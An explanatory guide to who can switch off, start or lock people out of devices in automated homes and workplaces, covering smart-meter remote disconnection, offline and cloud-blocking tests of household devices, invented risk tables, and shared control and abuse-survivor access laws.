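# Who holds the off-switch in an automated home or workplace, and how to limit what one party can do with it

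## The parts of an automation stack and what it means to hold its off-switch

In an automated home or workplace, software operates equipment such as heating, lighting, door locks, cameras, lifts and machine tools. Much of that software runs outside the building. A thermostat usually comes with a phone app, an account on the manufacturer's servers, and internal software that the manufacturer can replace over the internet. Some buildings also have AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by operating software, accounts or devices.

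The automation stack of an automated home or workplace is everything that runs the building, from the power supply and devices to the cloud accounts and AI models. An off-switch is any means of stopping a device or service in the stack, or of stopping a person from using it. The people in the building have some of the off-switches, and companies, employers, landlords and public bodies have others. One company can often use the same off-switch on millions of buildings. A holder is anyone who can use an off-switch, with or without the right to do so, including a thief with a stolen password.

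### The layers, and one command

Mains power is the bottom layer of the stack, and everything above it depends on it. Even a gas boiler needs electricity for its pump and controls. The householder can cut the supply at the fuse box, the energy supplier can often cut it through the meter, and the network operator can cut it to a whole district. Since 13 August 2026, Britain has had a new protocol for rotating such cuts between areas in a shortage, under a decision by the energy regulator Ofgem, *GC0176 Grid Code and DCRP/MP/25/06 Distribution Code proposed changes* (2026).

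The next part of the stack is the device and its firmware, the software stored inside it. A thermostat's firmware compares the room temperature with the target and opens or closes a relay, the small electric switch that turns the boiler on and off. The firmware also largely determines the device's fail state, which is what it does when it loses power, its network connection or access to its account. One thermostat may keep following its last schedule while another stops heating, and a door lock may stay locked or unlock.

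Many devices communicate by short-range radio with a hub, a box in the building that passes their messages on. Some hubs also store the schedules and rules, so the devices work without the manufacturer's servers, an arrangement called local control. The hub connects to the home or office network, which an internet provider or an IT department can cut or filter.

The manufacturer's cloud is a set of servers outside the building that store each customer's settings and relay commands. A phone app often sends its commands there even when the phone and the thermostat are in the same room. User accounts determine whose commands the cloud accepts. An administrator is the person or account that sets what other users may do, and might be the parent who installed the system, a landlord or a facilities manager. An AI model may sit above the accounts and turn ordinary sentences into commands. It usually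 runs on the computers of a model provider, the company whose model the agent or product depends on.

Governments operate little of this themselves, but they can give orders to any company in the chain that falls under their law. In written answers to the Dutch parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), the climate minister confirmed a power to order electricity network operators to take measures. The British *Scoping guidance for the load control subsector* covers companies that can turn many customers' electricity use up or down, because switching many loads at once can disturb the grid. It uses 300 megawatts as a threshold for designating them.

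Suppose a tenant says "turn off the heating" to a voice assistant. The assistant sends the words through the router to the model provider, where the AI model converts them into an instruction to turn off the thermostat. The agent passes the instruction to the thermostat manufacturer's cloud, with a digital token showing that the tenant's account has granted the agent access. The cloud checks whether the administrator allows that account to change the heating. If so, it sends a message through the same router to the hub, the hub forwards it by radio, and the firmware opens the relay. The boiler stops but still has mains power, so its frost protection can restart it on a cold night. It could not restart if the tenant had switched it off at the fuse box. A government order affects this chain only indirectly, for instance by making the manufacturer close the tenant's account.

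That route is one control path, meaning everything a command passes through to get from a holder to a device. The same boiler can also be controlled through the dial on the wall, the schedule in the hub and the meter. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, compared six mechanisms for steering household appliances from outside. They included direct control of the appliance, control through a home energy manager or a new kind of smart meter, and control by an aggregator, a company that adjusts many customers' consumption together. Blocking one path leaves the others open. If the model provider withdraws its service, the tenant loses the voice command but can still turn the dial.

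Holders also differ in reach, the number of people they can affect with one decision. Someone at the fuse box can stop every device in one house, while a thermostat manufacturer can stop only its own thermostats, but in every house that has one.

### Four acts and two kinds of off-switch

Whoever holds the off-switch can do more to a device than stop it. There are four acts to distinguish, because a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

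| Act | Heating | Front door lock |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The boiler goes cold in January | The motor no longer turns the bolt |
| Start | The boiler runs for a month in an empty house | The bolt opens at 3 a.m. |
| Change behaviour | The highest setting drops from 22°C to 17°C | The door opens only in office hours |
| Lock people out | The owner's password stops working | The tenant's entry code disappears |

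Locking people out makes the other acts harder to undo. A household that finds its heating off can normally turn it back on within a minute. But if the holder has also removed the household's account and the thermostat has no dial, the heating stays off until somebody replaces the hardware.

People also use the word "off-switch" both for a control that stops a machine, such as the red button on factory equipment, and for one that cuts people off from a service, such as the remote disconnect in an electricity meter. A good arrangement protects the ability to stop machines and limits the ability to cut people off, so the two kinds of switch need nearly opposite designs. An emergency stop should work at once, for anyone standing nearby, without a password. A command that cuts people off should be slow, need more than one person's consent and be easy to undo.

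A single mechanism often does both jobs. A landlord can use the same remote "heating off" command to shut down a faulty boiler or to force a tenant out by leaving the home cold.

### The smart meter's remote disconnect

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, of Cambridge University's Computer Laboratory, asked this question about smart meters in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010). A smart meter records electricity or gas use in short intervals and exchanges data with the energy company. Utilities in Europe and North America were about to install hundreds of millions of them, each with a switch to cut off the supply remotely. Light Blue Touchpaper's post announcing the paper, also titled *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), gave the British share of the plan as 47 million meters.

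The main reason for putting an off-switch in smart meters was unpaid bills. European suppliers could not simply cut off customers who failed to pay. They could move them to a prepayment tariff, but that took court orders and home visits, and in some neighbourhoods staff risked violence. A smart meter let the supplier change the tariff remotely. Enel, the Italian utility, had already installed over 30 million such meters and saved a great deal this way. *On the security economics of electricity metering*, a companion paper by Anderson and Fuloria, noted that utilities also wanted to disable meters remotely to reduce energy theft. The switch also let operators ration power in a shortage by cutting off single households. Previously, everyone on the same feeder cable as a police station had kept their supply.

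The paper noted that this last use had a political side. Britain planned to route all meter communications through a central government facility, which a government could in principle use to black out families who missed an energy-saving target. The paper identified no immediate threat of this, but it covered misuse by a switch's lawful holder as well as by hackers.

Anderson and Fuloria argued that remote disconnect creates a new kind of national vulnerability because it puts a switch in every home and connects all of them to one control centre. Anyone who wanted to black out a country previously had to attack power stations, transmission lines or substations, which operators were defending better and better. In their scenario, an attacker takes over the control centre and sends every meter a command to interrupt supply, then a second command that replaces the meters' cryptographic keys,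 the secret numbers used to check that a command is genuine. The energy company then cannot switch anyone back on. Electricians and householders have to bridge the meters by hand with jump leads, some homes have no power for weeks, and people die of cold, failed medical equipment or electrocution.

This was a thought experiment, and it depends on the meter design having no protection against such commands. It still shows how the four acts combine. The design had an OFF message and an ON message (with an amount, such as 100 kilowatt-hours), and it allowed changes of tariff, software and keys. In the scenario, stopping the supply did the harm, and locking the company out made it last. A software fault could also cause a blackout without an attacker. A technician can repair 100 broken routers in a few hours, but nobody can repair 8 million meters that quickly.

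### What Anderson and Fuloria proposed

The remedies had to let the right people restore power while keeping the meter useful for collecting payment. An emergency "on" button for every customer would not do this, because customers in debt would press it and criminals would sell the method.

Some safeguards work at the meter itself. One proposal was that a meter should announce a move to prepayment and then wait, say, fourteen days, so that a mass attack by that route would be discovered before it took effect. Another safeguard, which was already common on prepayment meters, is a red button that releases about 20 extra kilowatt-hours when the credit runs out, enough for two or three days in a typical British home. The button is a limited local override, a control at the device that takes precedence over remote commands. However, commands for emergency rationing could not wait fourteen days,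 and the button helps only while an attacker cannot replace the software that runs it.

For recovery after an attack, they borrowed shared control from nuclear command systems, in which certain combinations of officers can act if the leadership is dead. Each meter would recognise the keys of all six large British suppliers. If an attacker stole one company's key, that company's customers could sign up with another, which would take over their meters and restore supply. A thief who stole the second company's key could use the same mechanism to spread the attack, so the proposal required two companies, or a company and the regulator, to agree to each takeover. This resembles two-person approval, in which a sensitive command runs only after a second authorised person confirms it.

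The regulator's equipment could also enforce a rate limit of a few thousand takeovers a day, but this would slow the rescue as well as an attacker. At 5,000 a day, moving the four million customers in the example would take 800 days. Somebody would need the power to lift the limit, and that party would also have to be watched.

The paper also proposes backup keys, modelled on Microsoft Windows, which recognises a second update key that Microsoft keeps offline in a vault. Each meter manufacturer would build in its own main key and a backup, with a different backup for each country. If someone stole the main key, the backup would override it and certify a new one. The backup might stay in a bank vault until the regulator applied to a court for its release, because an insider with access to both keys could defeat the scheme. The paper does not settle who should be at the top of the chain. It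 discusses the regulator, the manufacturers, and a club in which any three energy companies could admit a fourth, though companies would probably be slow to admit competitors.

Anderson and Fuloria also wanted to limit what a command could do. A restricted language for writing tariffs would leave less room for faults and malice than a full programming language. In a shortage, the supplier should leave the power on and raise the price, for example from 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour for two hours. They thought this would largely remove the opportunity to abuse the switch. That seems too hopeful for prepayment customers. £10 of credit buys about 67 kilowatt-hours at 15p but under 7, roughly a day's use, at 150p. An attacker who left the high rate in place would soon cut these customers off, and the paper itself lists a punitive tariff among the disguised forms of "off".

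The paper's remaining proposals were tested procedures for reversing a bad update and for manual override, open publication of the design and test plan, and a safety case, which is a documented argument from manufacturers and energy companies that they had analysed every way of denying service. The paper also cautioned against too much standardisation. Three makes of electricity meter and six suppliers' applications would give eighteen combinations, and a single fault might not affect them all.

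### Meters today

Britain went ahead with the switch. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, in *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026), counted over 42 million smart and advanced gas and electricity meters, 72% of all meters in homes and small businesses. About 37 million smart meters were communicating remotely with a supplier.

Several of the 2010 ideas now have counterparts in UK smart metering. A supplier's command normally passes through the DCC, the company that runs the central network, to a communications hub in the building, and then by radio to the meter and its load switch. *CPA Security Characteristic Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2021), the UK National Cyber Security Centre's certification requirements, describes this chain and also requires that a meter be able to verify its own firmware. In DCC's *Securing energy in a digital world*,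 the company's security chief said the network is separate from the public internet and that staff monitor it day and night.

Suppliers also face a rate limit. Under the Smart Energy Code's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, a supplier's daily allowance of "critical" commands is zero until it files a number, and the DCC quarantines any commands above the allowance. Whether a particular disconnection command counts as critical depends on definitions elsewhere in the Code.

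There are also backup keys. Under SECAS's *SMKI Recovery Key Guidance*, the DCC may use them only after a separate body, the SMKI Policy Management Authority, decides that it should. That body has committed to holding exercises at least once a year. Because no court is involved, this process is faster than the 2010 proposal but less independent.

These protections have limits. For some business customers, a supplier may bypass the DCC and take over its role as go-between, according to the Smart Energy Code's *CPA Security Characteristic Smart Metering Communications Hub* (2026), so a workplace cannot assume that the DCC stands between it and its supplier. ISPreview's *Energy smart meters may soon link via UK home broadband connectivity* (2025) reported on plans to reach some meters through the customer's own broadband, which could expose them to the public internet.

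Much as Anderson and Fuloria expected, a magistrate no longer reviews the case before a supplier disconnects a home with a smart meter. Smart Energy GB's *Smart meter and disconnection*, from the body that promotes the meters, confirms that suppliers can disconnect a smart meter remotely under strict rules, after first trying to arrange a payment plan. The same rules apply to traditional meters, except that suppliers also need a warrant to disconnect one.

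The Dutch government chose to make remote disconnection an optional function of smart meters, in a draft decree covered by *Advies Raad van State* (2014) in the Staatscourant, the official gazette. Experience from a small first rollout had weakened the case for the function. Most fraud bypassed the meter, and network operators preferred to shed load at substations. The operators had already made it impossible to switch off meters as a group, but some risk remained, and after a successful attack staff might have to restore power by hand at each house.

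Network operators buy five components separately for the next generation of Dutch meters. A Chinese company, Kaifa, will supply 60% of the measuring modules. The minister told parliament in the Tweede Kamer answers that this module contains no switch and that nobody can turn it off remotely, so Kaifa would have no switch to misuse. Outsiders cannot check this because the operators keep their audit reports confidential.

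## Tracing who can switch each device and how many people they can reach

Most householders will never see an audit report on their thermostat, but they can learn a lot about who controls it by disconnecting things one at a time and seeing what stops working.

### Listing the devices and the routes to them

The first step is to list everything that has an app, an account or a network connection. The list will probably be longer than expected. *The connected home has entered its replacement era*, by the market research firm Parks Associates, reports that the average US household with internet access had 17.8 connected devices in early 2026, including phones, laptops and televisions. Services belong on the list too, such as the broadband contract, camera storage, AI assistants and any agreement that lets an energy company turn appliances down.

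Next to each device goes every control path to it. *Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* (2024), a survey of research on household devices, gives a usable checklist:

- buttons and dials on the device
- its sensors, including a microphone that picks up voice commands
- an app on the same local network
- an app that sends commands through the cloud
- another company's service with permission to use that cloud, such as IFTTT, which links products from different makers

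A single bulb may have all five. Parks Associates' *The Intelligent Home* found that households add new ways of controlling their devices and keep the old ones, using a big platform for some and separate apps for others.

Phone apps need two entries, one for use away from home and one for use on the home Wi-Fi. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that commands from a phone away from home have to pass through a cloud server. On the home Wi-Fi, commands may go straight to the device, but only a test will show whether they do.

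The list should also give each user's level of permission. Matter, a common standard for smart-home devices from different makers, has four levels: view, operate, manage and administer. Someone who can only view a thermostat's readings can't turn it off, while an administrator can change everyone else's access.

### Before disconnecting anything

Nobody should test medical equipment without a backup and the agreement of whoever maintains it. The same goes for any smart plug or circuit that supplies it, for fire alarms, and for the emergency buttons that older people use to call for help. Locks are safe to test with the door open, one person inside and a mechanical key outside. Heating is better tested on a mild day, because the pipes may freeze and burst if the thermostat fails in freezing weather. In a workplace, the maintenance contractor should test lifts, machine tools and cold stores.

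The tester should run the tests one at a time and restore everything to normal in between. The tester notes the fail state of each function as well as each device, because a device can lose some functions and keep others. Consumer Reports found that a Café oven in its laboratory would not use its convection-roast mode without Wi-Fi, although the oven had a physical button for it.

It also matters who can reach the manual control. *Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?* (Lazzaro, De Angelis and colleagues, 2024) points out that a disabled person may be in the same room as a smart oven and still depend on the app to turn it off.

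### Disconnecting the internet

In *What happens to your smart home when the internet goes down?*, Slater-Robins recommends disconnecting the internet but leaving the router on, so that a phone on the home's Wi-Fi can still operate any device that accepts local commands. Mobile data should be off, because many phones switch to it when the Wi-Fi has no internet. ABB's *Stay Connected to your Smart Panel During an Internet Outage*, a support page for an electrical panel, gives the settings to change. The test should last long enough to include a scheduled event, such as the thermostat's evening setting.

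ETSI EN 303 645, the European security standard for consumer devices, is a benchmark for the results. In the wording reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, it recommends that devices stay "locally functional" without a network and recover cleanly after a power cut, though many products fall short of this.

Lazzaro and colleagues published the largest offline measurement. They used a firewall to keep 41 popular devices off the internet, had a script tap the controls in each phone app, and checked whether any data passed between phone and device on the local network. No data passed for 22 devices. One of these, a light strip, accepted local commands from other software, which left 21 without any local control over the network. The researchers concluded that these 21 did not meet a guideline from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that devices should keep working if their cloud service fails.

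The 21 devices included doorbells and cameras, which are of little use without an app, but also a coffee maker and an air fryer, which someone may well be able to start by hand. So it doesn't follow that half of all home devices stop working offline.

Two older experiments tested what the devices could still do. In *Closing the Blinds* (2017), four of seven devices kept limited functions behind a firewall and three became useless. For *Network Service Dependencies in Commodity Internet-of-Things Devices* (2019), Yadav, Brown and colleagues cut off eight devices for an hour in 2018, and only a smart plug and a smoke alarm worked as usual. Two smart speakers responded to their wake words but could only tell the user to check the connection. The paper also lists the Hive thermostat among the devices that stopped working properly, although controlling a boiler seems to need only information from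 inside the house. The samples are small and the researchers counted different things, so comparing their results does not show whether products have improved.

A buyer can predict some of this from the packaging. Home Assistant, a home-automation program that runs on the owner's own hardware, can operate Zigbee, Z-Wave, Thread or Matter devices without an internet connection, but if the connection fails, it loses contact with devices that work only through a manufacturer's cloud.

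### Blocking only the manufacturer's servers

Blocking the manufacturer's servers while the rest of the internet still works simulates what happens when a company closes down or withdraws a product. Many routers can log the addresses that a device contacts and block chosen ones. To find out who owned each address, Jin and colleagues first looked up the organisation behind it. If that was not the manufacturer or app developer, they searched the privacy policy for its name. They classed any organisation still unexplained as a third party.

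Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *Blocking without Breaking*, automated this kind of test for 31 devices. They blocked one server at a time, restarted the device, triggered its main function and checked whether it worked, repeating this at least ten times. Sixteen devices still performed their main function with at least one server blocked. A TP-Link plug, for example, contacted four servers and needed only one. The other fifteen devices needed every server they contacted. No device needed a server run by an advertiser or other third party, but some needed the manufacturer's own servers.

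The researchers kept the phone off the home network, so they tested only the cloud path. A device that failed might still have obeyed a local command. Each trial took place within minutes of a restart, so a device that shuts down after several days without contact would have passed. A household running its own test should leave the block in place for a couple of weeks.

An outage of Google's home services in August 2026 was an unplanned version of this test. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again* that devices silently failed to respond to voice commands. International Business Times' *Google Nest and Home Devices Down?* added that some users lost app control and scheduled routines, and that rebooting or resetting the devices did not help. A factory reset is a poor idea in any such outage, since a device may need the same servers to set itself up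 again.

### Suspending the main account

The account test shows what happens if the main login disappears. Before starting, the owner should check that the recovery codes work and that the recovery email does not depend on the same login. A household only needs to sign out on every phone and speaker. An office can suspend a spare account with the same permissions as the real one. Deleting the account is too risky because deletion may be permanent.

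Signing out understates the danger of the company suspending the account. A signed-out account still exists on the company's servers, and its schedules may keep running, but a suspension might stop them.

The test should also cover people who are supposed to have lost access. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) describes a flaw in devices that keep one list of authorised users in the cloud and another on the device. On the Tuya platform, a device could keep accepting a guest's local commands after the owner had removed the guest from the cloud list. To check for this, the owner should remove a test user and then try to control the device from that user's phone on the home Wi-Fi.

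Restarting the router does not remove anyone's access. In the experiments in *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems* (2025), existing logins remained valid after every Wi-Fi reconnection, change of network address and router reboot.

### Cutting and restoring the power

With the power off, the tester records what still works on battery and whether each lock is open or shut. What each device does when the power returns matters just as much, because a bulb may come on at full brightness in the middle of the night, or a smart plug may stay off and leave a freezer without power. The test is worth repeating with the internet disconnected, since electricity may return before broadband after a storm.

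When Yadav and colleagues restarted their router, an Amazon Echo speaker unexpectedly connected to the university's open Wi-Fi instead of rejoining their network, which gave it a control path that nobody had listed.

### Paths that people miss

The company that runs a device's cloud is often not the brand on the box. *Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices* (2018) explains that platform companies give manufacturers ready-made development kits. A bulb, a plug and a vacuum cleaner from three brands may therefore all depend on one company's servers. Matching server names in the router's log strongly suggest that they do.

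Devices on separate clouds can still share a single login, because many apps let people sign in with a Google, Apple or Microsoft account. Whoever controls that account, including a thief or the company that issued it, can then get into every device that uses it. The same account often receives the password-reset emails for everything else.

Installers are easy to overlook once they have left. An alarm company or heat-pump engineer may set up a system under a professional account and keep that account for maintenance, and the customer's app may not show it. The owner should ask for a written list of accounts with access when the work is finished, and again when the contract ends. The list may be incomplete. Nino, Minning and Guan (2026), in *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance*, found flaws in Matter that could let a landlord or repair visitor with brief access to a home keep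 control of its devices after leaving.

Some equipment bypasses the router through its own mobile connection. The Norwegian transport operator Ruter looked for such connections in two electric buses, driving them in underground mines to block external signals (Fortune, 2025). Ruter reported in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach the control system for its bus's battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card, and could in theory stop the bus. The other bus, from the Dutch maker VDL, could not receive software updates remotely.

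Yutong called remote control technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that these updates do not affect vehicle control. Ruter had found a connection but did not report using it to stop a bus.

Lifts, alarm panels and solar inverters can have SIM cards too. To check for one, the tester unplugs the router and opens the device's app on a phone using mobile data. If the readings keep updating, the device has another internet connection.

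Whoever filters the network also holds an off-switch. Sibnet.ru's *Умная техника в России «съехала с катушек»*, a Russian news report, described owners across the country who could no longer control vacuum cleaners, kettles, sockets and cameras through their apps. The likely cause was the state regulator's blocking of foreign cloud services, which was not aimed at household devices. Experts estimated that by April 2026 the regulator had blocked up to 85% of the internet addresses that smart homes use.

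### The iLife A11 robot vacuum

Some devices contact a server at intervals and stop working if they get no answer. They can therefore shut off without anyone acting, for example if the company that runs the server goes bankrupt.

The iLife A11 may be such a device. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* describes how its owner, an engineer named Harishankar, noticed that the vacuum was constantly sending data to its manufacturer. He blocked the servers that received the data but left the update servers open. The vacuum worked for a while and then would not turn on. It started normally at the service centre, but failed again after a few days at home. This happened several times before the centre refused further repairs because the warranty had expired.

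Harishankar took the vacuum apart and showed that the motors and sensors worked. He got into its operating system, which had no password, and found a logged command timestamped at the moment the vacuum had stopped. When he reversed the command and rebooted, the vacuum ran again.

From what he found, Harishankar inferred that the command had come from outside and was connected with his block. Tom's Hardware presents both inferences as fact and includes no comment from the manufacturer. Harishankar left open whether the command was a punishment or the result of an automatic rule.

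The repeated failures at home suggest a link with the blocked servers, but they do not show where the command came from. An employee could have sent it, a server could have sent it automatically to any vacuum that stopped reporting, or the vacuum's own software could have shut it down after too many failed connections and logged the shutdown. The service centre reset the firmware and used an open network, which would have fixed the fault in all three cases.

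Blocking the update servers as well would have helped distinguish these explanations. If a freshly reset vacuum had still stopped when it couldn't receive commands, the cause would have been inside it. This matters for tracing control because in one case an employee may be able to stop every A11 at will, while in another each vacuum stops by itself when it can't reach the servers.

### The record for each holder

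The test results go into a record with one line for each thing a holder can do. Each line states:

- the act: stop, start, change behaviour or lock people out
- the reach
- the time to effect, which may be seconds for a command, a night for an update or days for a missed check-in
- the number of people who must agree
- who can undo the act, and how fast

The time to undo a switch-off ends when the people affected have heat, light or access again by the quickest route, whether or not the holder has relented. Outsiders often cannot find out how many people at a company must agree to switch a device off. In that case, it is best to record the number as "unknown" and plan as if one person could do it alone.

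Reach is the most striking figure in the record, but it is misleading without the last two entries. The number of people who must agree affects how likely a harmful command is. If twenty employees can each send a stop command alone, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of sending a harmful one through a mistake, a grudge or a stolen password, the yearly risk is about 2%. If any two of them have to act together, there are 190 possible pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and the risk falls to about 0.02%. This assumes that the lapses are independent, but a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it, so the real improvement is smaller.

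How much harm the act does depends on how long it takes to undo. One rough measure is person-hours lost, the reach multiplied by the average number of hours until people have the function back. When each repair needs a visit, the average wait grows with the reach. If *N* homes need a visit and tradespeople can repair *r* homes a day, the last home waits *N*/*r* days and the average home about half as long. The total wait is then about *N*²/(2*r*) home-days, so doubling the number of homes quadruples it.

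### An invented household with 18 devices

The figures in this example and the next are invented. A family of four has four phones, three laptops, two televisions, a smart speaker, a thermostat, a front-door lock, a doorbell camera, three bulbs, a smart plug and a robot vacuum. The devices come from several vendors, and one parent's login opens every app. The bulbs, plug and vacuum share a device cloud.

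The tests went fairly well. Without the internet, the family could still use the thermostat's dial, the lock's keypad (it has no keyhole), the wall switches, and the buttons on the plug and vacuum. Going round the house took them about six minutes. Only the doorbell camera, which the table leaves out, was useless.

| Holder and act | Reach | Time to effect | Must agree | Who can undo it, and how fast | Person-hours lost |
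|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login company's service stops | 30 million | Seconds | Unknown | Household, 6 minutes | 3 million |
| Device cloud stops | 5 million | Seconds | Unknown | Household, 6 minutes | 500,000 |
| Thermostat maker sends an update that disables the thermostat | 400,000 | One night | Unknown | Heating engineers, 20 days on average | 192 million |
| Lock installer deletes every customer's codes | 600 | One minute | 1 | Locksmiths, 60 hours on average | 36,000 |
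| Parent removes the rest of the family | 3 | Seconds | 1 | The others, by resetting devices, 24 hours | 72 |

The 20 days is the average wait for a replacement thermostat. The thermostat maker's 400,000 users live in 160,000 homes, and engineers can replace 4,000 thermostats a day, so the last home waits 40 days. The installer's 200 homes need a locksmith, and locksmiths can visit 40 homes a day, so the last home waits 5 days.

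The thermostat maker ranks third by the number of people it can reach but first by person-hours lost, with 64 times the login company's figure. This is because the thermostat's dial depends on the same firmware, so a bad update would disable the dial too.

The family's ranking is different again, since it depends only on how long they would have to wait. The thermostat maker comes first, followed by the lock installer and then the parent. The login company and the device cloud, which can reach by far the most people, come last. The family would therefore gain little from changing its smart speaker and much more from a lock with a keyhole and a plain thermostat that an electrician wires in as a backup.

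### An invented office with 40 people

The office has one account provider for email, files and logins, and the office manager is the only administrator of those accounts. An outside IT company manages the office's laptops and those of 59 other offices of the same size. The landlord runs the door badges for the whole building.

| Holder and act | Reach | Must agree | Who can undo it, and how fast |
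|---|---|---|---|
| Account provider has a general outage | 100 million | Unknown | Provider, 6 hours |
| IT company erases every client's laptops | 2,400 | 1 | IT company, 30 days on average |
| Landlord's system rejects all badges | 900 | 1 | Receptionist with a master key, 15 minutes |
| Account provider suspends this office | 40 | None, automatic | Provider, 10 days after an appeal |
| Office manager locks everyone else out | 39 | 1 | Provider, 3 days |

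All of these take effect within minutes. A general outage is the most likely to reach the news. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected at least hundreds of thousands of users, including police departments, schools and governments. Bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, rather than attacks, caused most of the year's major cloud failures.

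In the invented office, though, the outage ranks only fourth when the rows are sorted by waiting time. The IT company ranks first because it has 2,400 laptops to rebuild and can do 40 a day. If it had erased only this office's laptops, rebuilding them would have taken a day.

The account provider appears twice, and suspending the office's account is worse for the office than a failure of the whole service. The provider's engineers start work at once on a failure that affects 100 million people, but when an automatic check suspends one small customer, nobody else notices and the customer has to wait in a queue to appeal.

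The office manager ranks last by reach but third by waiting time. This is also the easiest problem to fix. A second administrator could restore everyone's accounts in about ten minutes, provided that neither administrator can remove the other alone.

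## Sharing control among the people who live or work under one administrator

In the invented office, one manager could lock out 39 colleagues because nobody else had administrator rights. Many real households also have only one administrator, though they never chose to. One person buys the devices, creates the account with a personal email address and adds the others later, if at all. The app usually treats that first account as the owner's.

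An owner account's powers vary by product, but in a house with many connected devices, the administrator can watch the hall camera and read the door lock's record of who came home when. The administrator can also change entry codes, set the heating from another city, mute a speaker or make it play at night, and remove everyone else's access. Most of these actions take seconds, and the people inside may mistake them for a device fault.

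### Studies of shared homes

*We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "pilot users", who introduce new functions to a smart home, from "passenger users", who do not. Pilots often end up with more control over the devices than the rest of the household. According to a summary in *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024), Geeng and Roesner (2019) similarly emphasised the role of the "driver" of a household's smart devices, and traced tensions through the phases of a device's life. An agreement about who controls the devices, made when they are installed, will therefore probably need to be reviewed later.

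Smart-home products have made sharing control harder. *Who's Controlling My Device?* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 72 people, most of whom had used smart-home devices. Sixty-four had needed to revisit their settings after another authorized user changed them. Most platforms gave a user either full control or none, and anyone given full control could add strangers or reconfigure devices without the owner's consent. Matter's four permission levels improve on this if the household's app lets people set them.

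Sikder and colleagues built Kratos+, software that collects each person's wishes and automatically resolves conflicts using their roles and priorities. They tested it on 337 access rules, including 231 conflicts, and it resolved every conflict. In a separate trial, 43 users gave it an average of 4.6 out of 5. The tests show that the software applies a household's priorities correctly, but they don't show whether those priorities are fair. If one person has the top priority, that person will presumably decide the thermostat setting in most disagreements.

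Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, also worked on design for several users, with a study in people's homes. But software can only settle disagreements that people know they have, and someone who doesn't know that the doorbell records sound can't object to it. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), which drew on 13 interviews and a survey, reviews earlier research on household conflicts over devices. Some came from unequal power or incompatible incentives, and others from differences in what people knew and expected.

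Physical controls help people who don't administer the system, because using them requires no account. For *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 smart-home owners and interviewed eight of them. They found that when something broke or behaved unpredictably, people went back to controlling the device directly.

The samples lean towards people who run the system. Zaidi and colleagues surveyed owners, and 57 of the 72 people in the Sikder survey knew how to set up devices. That survey also grouped tenants with visitors as "guests", and 68 participants wanted apps to revoke guests' access automatically. These results reflect what owners want, and tenants might well answer differently.

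### Partners, abuse and separation

Most couples can settle a disagreement about the heating by talking, but an abusive partner can use administrator rights for coercive control, a pattern of behaviour that takes away another person's freedom. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* summarises research on abusers who used smart devices to control a home's temperature, hot water and lighting.

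It is hard to say how common this is. *Connected devices* (California Legislature, 2025), a law better known as SB 50, cites in its findings a National Network to End Domestic Violence figure that 97% of domestic violence programmes report that abusers misuse technology. The figure is a share of programmes, not victims, and covers every kind of technology.

An administrator who moves out can still control the home's devices, because they keep the login and the person who stays may have no rights in the app. Three sets of rules in the United States now let a survivor ask a company to end that control. The oldest is the Safe Connections Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117–223* (2022), which covers phones on a shared plan. Phone companies have had to comply with its line-separation rules since July 2024, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Compliance Date of July 15,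 2024* (2024). California has added rules for cars, including the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 28224*, and for other connected devices, in SB 50. All three require the company to act within two business days of receiving a complete request.

| | Phone on a shared plan (US) | Connected car (California) | Other connected device (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Take the survivor's or the abuser's line off the shared contract | End the other person's remote access | End the abuser's access, or explain a reset that needs no password |
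| What the applicant must show | Evidence of the abuse | The vehicle's identification number and proof of legal possession | Evidence of the abuse and of exclusive possession or control |
| What falls outside | Business accounts | Rental companies' cars | Devices over ten years old or no longer supported |

None of these rules lets the company ask the other account holder for permission. For cars, a court order that gives one person exclusive use overrides a title in both names. California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 28226* bars the carmaker from giving the removed person any new information about the driver or vehicle after the cut-off. The car procedure requires no evidence of abuse, so it is quicker for a survivor with the right papers, but an abuser who holds the only title could presumably also use it to cut off the victim. IAPP's *New state laws protect abuse survivors from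 misuse of vehicle connectivity* reports that New York has a similar law.

SB 50 requires more, including documentation of the abuse and proof of exclusive possession. A survivor does not need a conviction to document the abuse, and a police report or a signed statement from a social worker or doctor can be enough. Proof of exclusive possession is harder to get. Someone who still lives with the abuser will rarely have it, so the law helps mainly after a separation. Amazon already takes such requests through its customer service, and its *California Device Protection Request* lists the same requirements. Courts can fine a company or an abuser up to $2,500 per violation for each device.

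Removing an abuser's access secretly is also difficult. SB 50 forbids the company to notify the abuser, but an abuser whose app stops working will probably guess why. AT&T's *Understanding the Safe Connections Act* (2024) explains that the account holder receives an alert when a phone line leaves the plan, though not before. *Access to connected vehicle service* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the most dangerous time for someone with a violent partner is when they decide to leave. A survivor should therefore talk to a domestic violence adviser, on a device the abuser can't check, before changing any setting.

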